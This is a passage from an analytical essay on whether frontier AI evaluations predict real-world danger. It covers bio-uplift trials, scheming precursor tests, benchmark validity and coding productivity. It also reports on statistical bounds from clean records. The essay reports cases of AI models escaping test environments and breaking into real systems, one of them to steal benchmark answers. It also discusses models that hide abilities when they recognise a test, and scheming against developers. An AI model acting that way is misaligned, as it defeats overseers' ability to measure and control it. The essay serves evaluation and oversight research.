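The laboratory trial couldn't establish whether Anthropic had raised a false alarm about Claude Opus 4. Participants used Opus 4 alongside several other models, and the result was compatible with a doubling of success, so the trial couldn't rule out the danger. Anthropic kept the same classification for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

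"Can't rule it out" has become less informative as models have improved. When models still scored below experts on the benchmarks, a low score could help rule out the risk. Now that even open-weight models beat the experts, benchmark scores can hardly rule it out for any new frontier model, so the precaution applies to all of them and the benchmark no longer affects the decision. That may be acceptable when the precaution is extra safeguards, but if it were a ban, every new frontier model would be banned until someone built a better test.

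The thresholds are also vague. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, in documentation for a model released in April 2026, said it was hard to be confident about whether a model passed even the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A validation study needs a definite criterion, so the thresholds would have to be clarified before anyone could develop a better test.

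Reflection AI drew the opposite conclusion from weak evidence when it released Beam, an open-weight model, in November 2026. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test, with almost twice the experts' reference score. The company then ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Half used Beam, and half used Kimi K3, a competing open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous biological project and did no laboratory work.

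Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference wasn't statistically significant and treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. It rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning the model doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models.

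The report also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show that, because nobody in it worked without a model. Also, only ten people used Beam, so even if none of them wrote a workable plan, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, by the formula PCAST applied to forensic studies.

The comparison with Kimi K3 does suit Reflection AI's question of whether Beam adds to what people can already download. That question is fair for a single release, but if every developer asks only that, many small increases could add up to a large one without any model failing its test.

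METR's plan to check benchmarks with regular trials depends on developers being able to correct their mistakes afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI can tighten their safeguards if a later trial shows more uplift. Reflection AI can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so an open-weight release needs stronger evidence beforehand. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for its more capable models.

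## Do other frontier AI evaluations predict what happens outside the test?

Outside biology, most researchers who study predictive validity test whether one evaluation predicts results on another. The few who have measured real work have found little relation between benchmark gains and output, although their measures of output have problems too. For hacking and automated AI research, the evidence comes from accidents and from one company's internal data.

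### An early-warning test, checked afterwards

Company safety policies often rely on precursor evaluations, which test for abilities a model would need to do something dangerous. If models pass these tests before they become dangerous, the developer has time to act. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines whether this worked for the precursor evaluations of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

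The danger was scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers or users to reach a goal. In May 2024 Apollo built tests of two components of scheming, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know. In one task, a model had to write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocked, so it had to notice and change the filter. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

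Apollo later ran 22 models 100 times on each test. For each difficulty level, it combined ten thresholds on the precursor score with ten on the scheming score. A good pair would support a claim such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". A model that scored below the precursor threshold but above the scheming threshold counted as a miss (a false negative). A model that crossed the precursor threshold but not the scheming one counted as a false alarm.

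Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high (0.85, for example) that the claim was almost trivially true. Many of the more useful pairs produced misses. Apollo rated the predictive power low to medium, depending on the analysis, and called it "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions.

The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were neutral or misleading. To pass a hard one, a model often needed one unusual insight, such as suspecting that something was altering its output. Even very capable models often didn't check for this and scored zero. A developer waiting for models to pass the hard tests could have received the warning only after models had begun to scheme.

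The precursor scores correlated at 0.82 with a general measure of capability, while the scheming scores correlated at only 0.41, so the precursor scores may mainly reflect how capable a model was overall.

Apollo warns against drawing broad conclusions. It describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, on a small set of tests it thinks it could improve. The scheming tests also mix what a model can do with what it tends to do, so a pure ability test could never fully predict their results. On the other hand, Apollo looked for good thresholds after it had the scheming results, whereas a regulator would have to choose them beforehand. The scheming tests are also artificial, so even predicting their results perfectly wouldn't have shown how models behave in real use.

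Apollo's main advice is to test the dangerous ability directly where possible. This removes one inference, from the precursor to the ability, but gives up some of the warning time that precursors were meant to provide.

### Benchmarks checked against other benchmarks

Few benchmark makers provide the evidence that a lender or a test publisher would need. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially revised benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved, but Caban found similar gaps in more recent work. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 gave no measure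 of agreement between judges that corrects for chance.

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work, so buyers and regulators might reasonably expect them to measure something that exam questions miss. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this on a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations, each one model at one effort setting. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve of the leaderboard's benchmarks, four of them "economic".

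Zhu first looked for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. The economic benchmarks didn't form a group of their own, so by this test they don't measure a distinct ability.

Zhu's predictive test gave a different result. Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, and it reversed under another family of statistical methods, though those methods fitted the data less well. The gain suggests that the scores contain some information that a single average loses. But the same was true of the non-economic benchmarks, and Zhu never hid all four economic benchmarks at once, so the result doesn't show that the economic benchmarks add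 information the others lack.

The more important result for a regulator is that a model's release date accounted for about half the variation in the dominant factor. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two scores will correlate across models of different ages. Scores on a poetry benchmark might even appear to predict cyberattacks if both rose over the same years. A validation study therefore needs to compare models released at about the same time. Zhu also notes that both tests use only leaderboard data, so they do not show whether the scores predict performance in professional work.

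Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, used more varied outcomes. They gave 23 open-weight models four well-known common-sense benchmarks and eight other tasks that seem to require common sense, such as following a character's mistaken belief or recognising sarcasm. The benchmarks consistently predicted performance well on only two tasks, one about false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. On average, a model's rank changed by six places out of 23 between a benchmark and a task. Once the researchers allowed for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, none of the correlations remained significant, although 23 models are too few to rule out a real effect.

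Other researchers had repaired the benchmarks by removing or rewriting faulty questions, but the repaired versions predicted no better. One original benchmark correlated at 0.88 with the false-belief task, while its rewritten version correlated at only 0.35. A regulator that replaces a flawed test with a repaired one can't assume that the old validity evidence still applies or that the new test is more predictive.

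These models had at most 72 billion parameters, and some tasks had only a few dozen questions, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models. The tasks were still tests, although less familiar ones.

### Coding scores and finished work

Software offers a better criterion, because developers do real work with AI every day and much of that work is public. In the best-known early study, from the first half of 2025, METR randomly assigned the tasks of 16 experienced open-source developers to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but the tools of that time are now long out of date.

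METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, much as a study of a hiring test misses the applicants the employer rejected. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12%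 on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown and is redesigning the study.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites other field experiments with results ranging from no significant change in completed work to a significant increase. All of these trials compare working with AI to working without it, so they don't show whether models with higher benchmark scores are more useful.

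That comparison became possible when a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, starting on 12 June 2026. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models solve problems taken from real software projects. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 Fable 5 users and 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout. The main outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that a project merged, or accepted, within seven days. Hua compared how this share changed in the two groups, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups.

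Hua also studied developers who switched to newer Claude models during 2026. The upgrades with published scores raised SWE-Bench Pro results by 5 to 18 points.

| Outcome | Effect of access to Fable 5 | Effect of upgrading |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within one hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
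| Requests merged per week | Not estimated | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and Hua concludes that the benchmark gains didn't lead to more finished work. But the main outcome had little room to improve, because Fable 5 users were already getting about 93% of their requests merged before the model's release. A rise of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would mean that Fable 5 prevented more than half of the failures. In a sample of 2,019 requests, developers had merged their own work 95% of the time, so a merge mainly shows that the author was satisfied.

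Hua replies that the other outcomes had more room to improve and didn't change either. This is a fair answer, but a count of merged requests doesn't measure the difficulty of the work, its quality or the time it took.

Hua's explanation, that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do, seems the most plausible. SWE-Bench Pro might then predict performance on hard problems but be irrelevant to most daily use. That would be a problem for a company choosing a model by its score, but less of one for a safety regulator, who worries about the few people attempting something hard. Average productivity is a poor guide to what those people could do with a stronger model.

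Measures of task length raise a similar problem. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes in February 2026, and the horizon has doubled about every 128 days since 2023, according to Dubach. That is about a sevenfold rise each year, and no measure of productivity has risen nearly as fast. These findings are compatible because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and a developer also spends time explaining a task and checking the result. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't necessarily save its user 12 hours.

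A trigger based on the time horizon would also depend heavily on one organisation. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's programme. Any bias in METR's tasks is hard to estimate without a comparable programme run by someone else. METR has also revised those tasks, and among the seven models Costa could compare, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A legal threshold of, say, eight hours would therefore mean something different whenever METR updated the test.

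### Break-ins during cyber tests

Evaluators test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and with cyber ranges, which are mock networks that it attacks in several steps. A high score shows that the model can break into practice systems. In 2026, several models also broke into real systems by mistake.

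In July, one of OpenAI's models escaped from its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the benchmark it was taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). In those incidents, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

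By September Anthropic had counted four incidents. In all of them, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

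These accidents show that the skills models use in cyber tests can sometimes work on real systems. Even a realistic mock network can't provide that evidence. If a regulator had used a range score to clear one of these models as unable to breach a real organisation, the accident would have exposed a false negative.

But they don't show how well range scores predict success. Six runs in 141,006 is not a success rate, because the other runs weren't failed attacks on real companies, and many may have had no internet connection. Nobody chose the targets, so they may have been unusually easy. To validate a range, researchers would need to compare several models' scores with the same models' success against a shared set of real targets. Companies already pay human experts to attack their systems, so such a study should be possible.

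The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, so the incidents are better evidence of capability than of what an ordinary user could do. They are also evidence of the models' tendencies, because Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. That recklessness contributed to the harm, but a range score wouldn't measure it.

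The Hugging Face case also shows how a score can mislead. If a model steals the answers, its score would overstate how well it solves the benchmark's problems and might understate its skill at breaking into real systems.

### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the company's own progress. The fear is that AI could improve so quickly that people lose the ability to check or control it. No simple test can show whether a model has reached this threshold, and the evidence Anthropic uses has changed several times.

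In a report early in 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small and because of how coarse its questions were and how it framed them. Staff may also have misjudged their own speed, as people did in earlier METR research.

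In August Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

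METR staff also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they estimated its models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

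This is the best outside evidence on the question, and clearly better than a staff survey. But METR measured progress with an index of benchmark scores. Faster gains on benchmarks probably reflect faster research, but Hua's results are a reason to doubt that real work improves as much. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

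On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the declaration on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration.

A company deciding how careful to be can reasonably act on a forecast, because waiting for proof could leave too little time. A forecast would be harder to defend as the basis for a legal prohibition. A developer that disagreed with it would ask how accurate such forecasts had been, and the regulator would have almost no record to show. Apollo's back-test, one of the few examples, would help the developer's case.

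### Weak elicitation and models that recognise a test

Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it good tools, clear instructions and enough time. If testers do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may fail a benchmark for trivial reasons, such as being blocked by a CAPTCHA. Evaluators who run hundreds of tasks can't realistically fix every such problem.

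Kapoor and colleagues took the opposite approach, testing an agent on one task with a generous budget and human help when it got stuck. The agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, and it succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. The attempt cost about $1,000. Developing the app accounted for only $25, and almost all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. One success shows that an agent can do the task, but not how often it would succeed.

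For many dangers, though, whether a model can do something at all matters more than its average score. If a model completes a harmful task in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, somebody who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, even though 5% would look reassuringly low on a benchmark. A trigger should therefore specify how many attempts, how much computing power and which tools the testers must allow. If testers later find a better method, scores will rise even though the model hasn't changed, and the regulator will have to reconsider the threshold.

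Weak elicitation is usually an honest mistake, and testers can reduce it by spending more. A model that recognises a test is a harder problem, because it may hide an ability or follow rules that it would break in real use. Repeating the test won't reveal this, since the model can give the same misleading result every time.

Suppose that in the earlier example of 200 models, three of the ten dangerous ones recognise the evaluation and hide their ability. The test's sensitivity falls from 90% to 63%, while its specificity doesn't change. The share of cleared models that are dangerous rises from about 0.6% to 2%. The true share could be higher, because more capable models are probably better at recognising tests. A validation study on older models, which rarely recognised tests, would still put the sensitivity at 90%.

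A model may remark that a situation looks artificial without changing what it does, so counting such remarks can exaggerate the problem and doesn't show how far a score is wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, argues that claims about test recognition need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. The most useful evidence would compare how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested with how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

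A test that looks artificial can produce false positives as well as false negatives, because a model may behave worse than it would in ordinary use when the setting suggests that nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's cyber incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they attacked real systems.

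## How can a test be validated when the harm has rarely or never happened?

Measuring predictive validity requires outcomes, and no AI model is known to have caused the kind of catastrophe that the strictest triggers are meant to prevent. A regulator therefore can't check a virology evaluation against engineered outbreaks the way a lender checks credit scores against defaults. It can still calculate how much evidence a record without catastrophes provides, and it can look for a measurable outcome to use in place of the catastrophe.

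### Successful prevention looks like a false alarm

When a policy trigger prevents a harm, no one can observe whether the harm would have happened without it. Suppose a regulator holds back a model that would have helped someone start an outbreak. No outbreak follows, but the same would be true if the model had been harmless, so the developer can plausibly claim that the test gave a false positive.

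Hospitals have the same problem with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns doctors when a patient with a serious infection is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 40% risk each, and prompt treatment prevents three quarters of the cases. Then 10 patients deteriorate instead of 40, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk fourfold. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* likewise finds that a model's apparent loss of accuracy after hospitals adopt it may be a sign that it is helping.

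Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If a model predicts that certain patients will die and doctors therefore withhold a life-saving treatment from them, more of those patients will die, and the model will look accurate.

People often call the first problem the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that name for a different problem, in which most cases of a disease come from people at low risk because there are so many of them. The same can happen with AI models. If 10 flagged models each have a 5% chance of causing a serious incident and 190 cleared models each have a 1% chance, nearly four fifths of the expected incidents will come from cleared models, even though a flagged model is five times as risky. A regulator therefore has to compare incidents per model rather than total incidents.

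Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning some hospitals to use a prediction model and others to do without it. Companies can do something similar with product changes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies companies that release or reject some changes based on an evaluation, without a live experiment. These companies don't learn how those changes would have done in an experiment, so they can't tell if the evaluation has stopped predicting the results. Schultzberg proposes running the experiment anyway on a random sample of those changes.

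An AI regulator can copy this only for the models it clears, since releasing the others would be too dangerous. It can thoroughly investigate a random sample of cleared models to find dangerous abilities that the first test missed.

### What a clean record rules out

PCAST's upper bound for forensic methods with no recorded errors applies to any clean record. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the failure rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

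$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Banks need this bound for loans to governments, other banks and large projects, where years can pass without a default. Recording the risk as zero would be reckless. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the upper bound as the estimate. Their method gives these results at 95% confidence:

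| Borrowers, with no defaults | Assumption | Highest plausible yearly default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Independent | 2.95% |
| 300 | Independent | 0.99% |
| 300 | Defaults tend to occur together | 2.78% |
| 300, followed for five years | Defaults tend to occur together | 0.37% |

A bank with 100 borrowers and no defaults can't rule out a default rate of nearly 3%. The evidence is even weaker when defaults are correlated. Borrowers share an economy, so 300 borrowers without a default may partly reflect one good year. Under a standard banking assumption, they provide about as much evidence as 106 independent borrowers.

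The same reasoning limits what anyone can conclude from the absence of AI catastrophes. Suppose developers had released 50 frontier models without a catastrophe. Even if the releases were independent, the chance of catastrophe per release could be as high as 5.8%. But they are not independent, because all 50 could have avoided catastrophe for the same reason, such as that no capable terrorist had yet tried to use a model.

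Pluto and Tasche showed how a bank that trusts its ranking of borrowers can get more from its data. If the 100 borrowers are the bank's safest, and 700 riskier ones also had no defaults, the safest group can't have a higher default rate than all 800 together. Assuming independence, the upper bound on the safest group's default rate falls from 2.95% to 0.37%. But the good record of safer borrowers doesn't lower the bound for the riskiest ones. Likewise, a clean record for weaker models can't put an upper limit on the danger of a stronger one, such as the newest frontier model.

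The bound also depends on how cautious the bank wants to be. For 300 independent borrowers, it is 0.23% at 50% confidence and 2.28% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate confidence levels and leave the choice to judgment, since the data can't determine which level is right.

### What 520 harmless answers prove

Evaluators can run far more prompts than there are models, but the same arithmetic applies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate *p* or at an acceptable rate half as high. If none of *n* prompts produces a harmful answer, then

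$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence of safety. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The third column below is for a regulator who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely.

| Worrying rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 harmless answers | Probability that the model has the worrying rate | Harmless answers needed to cut the odds tenfold |
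|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

A model that answers harmfully 1 time in 100 would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so giving none would be surprising and therefore informative. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the model would give none about 95% of the time, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from that result, even if the acceptable rate were zero.

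A single harmful answer can count in a model's favour when a regulator is deciding whether its rate of harmful answers is at a worrying level or a lower one. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, one harmful answer in 520 is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower one. If the worrying rate is 1 in 10,000, the same result nearly doubles the odds that the model has the worrying rate. This reasoning applies only to how often harm occurs, because one confirmed success is enough to show that a model can produce a working weapon design.

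For rare harms, making the test longer soon becomes impractical. Kaur shows that using a test on which safe and unsafe models get very different results is more efficient. Suppose a team of experts spends a week trying to draw out a dangerous ability, and would succeed with 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, which gives it the same error rates as the regulator's test in the example of 200 models. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 harmless answers if the worrying rate were 1 in 1,000.

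Evaluators need to know the team's success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones. If the team would also succeed with 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. Evaluators can estimate the success rate against unsafe models with a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. The control also has to behave like the real target, and it won't if the target recognises the test and hides its ability.

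All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Likewise, 100 messages from an expert count as one trial if each is based on the last reply.

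The prompts must also resemble real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks against 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, and the benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers write. Nobody outside the companies has a large enough sample of real attacks to check this.

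Two recent papers propose ways to estimate rare failures without tens of thousands of attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each query a continuous risk score, even when the answer is harmless, and extrapolates from a small test to the much larger number of queries in real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes altering a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sampling answers from this altered version, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Both methods could extend testing to rarer harms than Kaur's calculation allows. But they only estimate how often a model produces harmful text, so the regulator still has to connect the text to deaths or damage.

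### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers who can't wait for deaths often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. This stand-in is a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a treatment's effect on a surrogate can reveal whether it affects the real outcome. In plain terms:

- The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the outcome.
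- A treatment that changes the surrogate also changes the average outcome.

The second condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important "but of limited usefulness in practice".

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can happen when the condition fails. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The trial tested whether this saved lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 755 patients received one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The drugs did suppress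 the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes, but patients who took them were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) because the drugs caused other, fatal disturbances of heart rhythm. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of 10 months.

An AI safeguard could fail in a similar way. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks virology questions, and the model's score on a biology evaluation drops sharply. If the filter also drives malicious users to an open-weight model that nobody monitors, the risk of an attack could rise, even if the score was a good predictor of danger before the developer added the filter.

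A correlation between scores and harm across models doesn't establish that lowering the score lowers the harm. Researchers can show that only with many separate interventions, measuring each one's effect on both the score and the harm. Schultzberg tried this approach with 183 experiments in which a news site had shown readers different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how informative each headline was. The ratings were precise, but changes in them accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effect on clicks. This is a hard test, since readers may click on a headline because it is uninformative, but it shows that a precise measure can be a poor surrogate for the outcome.

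Given enough trials, an AI regulator could validate a benchmark as a surrogate for uplift in a laboratory, but it has no outbreaks against which to validate uplift itself.

Drug regulators sometimes act on a surrogate before anyone has fully validated it. Under the Food and Drug Administration's accelerated approval programme, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

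The results have been mixed. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 approved uses of cancer drugs and the roughly 179,000 older Americans who received them early. About 45% of the patients took a drug for a use where it proved to extend life, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, but three of the 90 approvals accounted for two thirds of the gain.

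Confirmation is also slow. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined 23 withdrawn US approvals that had been based on trials without a comparison group. These approvals had lasted an average of five years before withdrawal. Of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had missed their deadlines. Congress has since allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval, according to the agency's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025).

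A provisional AI trigger could work the same way, with a laboratory trial to confirm or refute the benchmark behind it. But five years would be far too long to wait, and the trial could confirm only that the benchmark predicts uplift.

### Testing each step separately

Engineers had to estimate the risk of nuclear meltdowns before many had happened. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 broke a meltdown into smaller failures, such as a broken pipe or a pump that didn't start, and combined their probabilities. Researchers now do the same for AI by dividing an attack into steps and estimating how much a model helps with each.

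Researchers can test the steps leading to a catastrophe, which are much more common than the catastrophe itself. Suppose an attack has four steps and an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Researchers would need to observe about 30,000 failed attempts at the whole attack to show that its success rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000, but 100 attempts at each step would give a rough estimate of that step's success rate.

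The estimate would be very rough. If 10 of 100 people complete a step, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. If all four rates were near 18%, the attack would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, ten times the estimated rate.

Dependence between steps can cause a larger error. A person who completes the first step is probably skilled, and so more likely to complete the rest. If the chance of success rises to 50% for each remaining step, the attack succeeds once in 80 attempts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most current models assume independence, usually without justification. Checking the assumption is laborious because a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related.

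Nuclear engineers could also list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for general-purpose AI. Testing the steps can therefore show that a known route to disaster is hard, or find the step where a safeguard would help most, but it cannot assess the risk from routes nobody has thought of.

Some steps toward a harm are too dangerous or illegal to test, so researchers ask experts for estimates instead. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a study by Murray in which cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve. They then estimated an attacker's chance of completing one step of a cyberattack with a model that capable, which turns a benchmark score into a probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025)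 notes that the American nuclear regulator also relies on expert estimates, but the paper recommends replacing them with realistic tests where possible.

### Counting milder incidents

Small cyberattacks are common, even though catastrophic ones are not. A regulator could check whether models with high hacking scores are used in more thefts and break-ins, after adjusting for how many people use each model. These counts would help show how scores relate to real harm, which is currently unknown. For example, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* notes that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has calibrated the scale against real outcomes.

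Yearly losses can also show that a forecast was wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and the damage hardly changes, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends reviewing the model. The review would have to consider whether better defences had prevented the losses. Otherwise, the regulator could mistake prevention for a false alarm.

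The data on cyberattacks are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that sources disagree widely about how much damage an attack did, and that databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to find attacks made without AI for comparison.

Even with perfect records, mild incidents would be good evidence about catastrophes only if both had similar causes. A hacking score that predicts break-ins at small firms might also predict attacks on a power grid, since the skills overlap. But the grid has stronger defences, and the attackers may be governments rather than thieves. There are hardly any mild incidents involving biological weapons to count.

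### Scoring the forecasters

Experts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, and researchers can check forecasts against events. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

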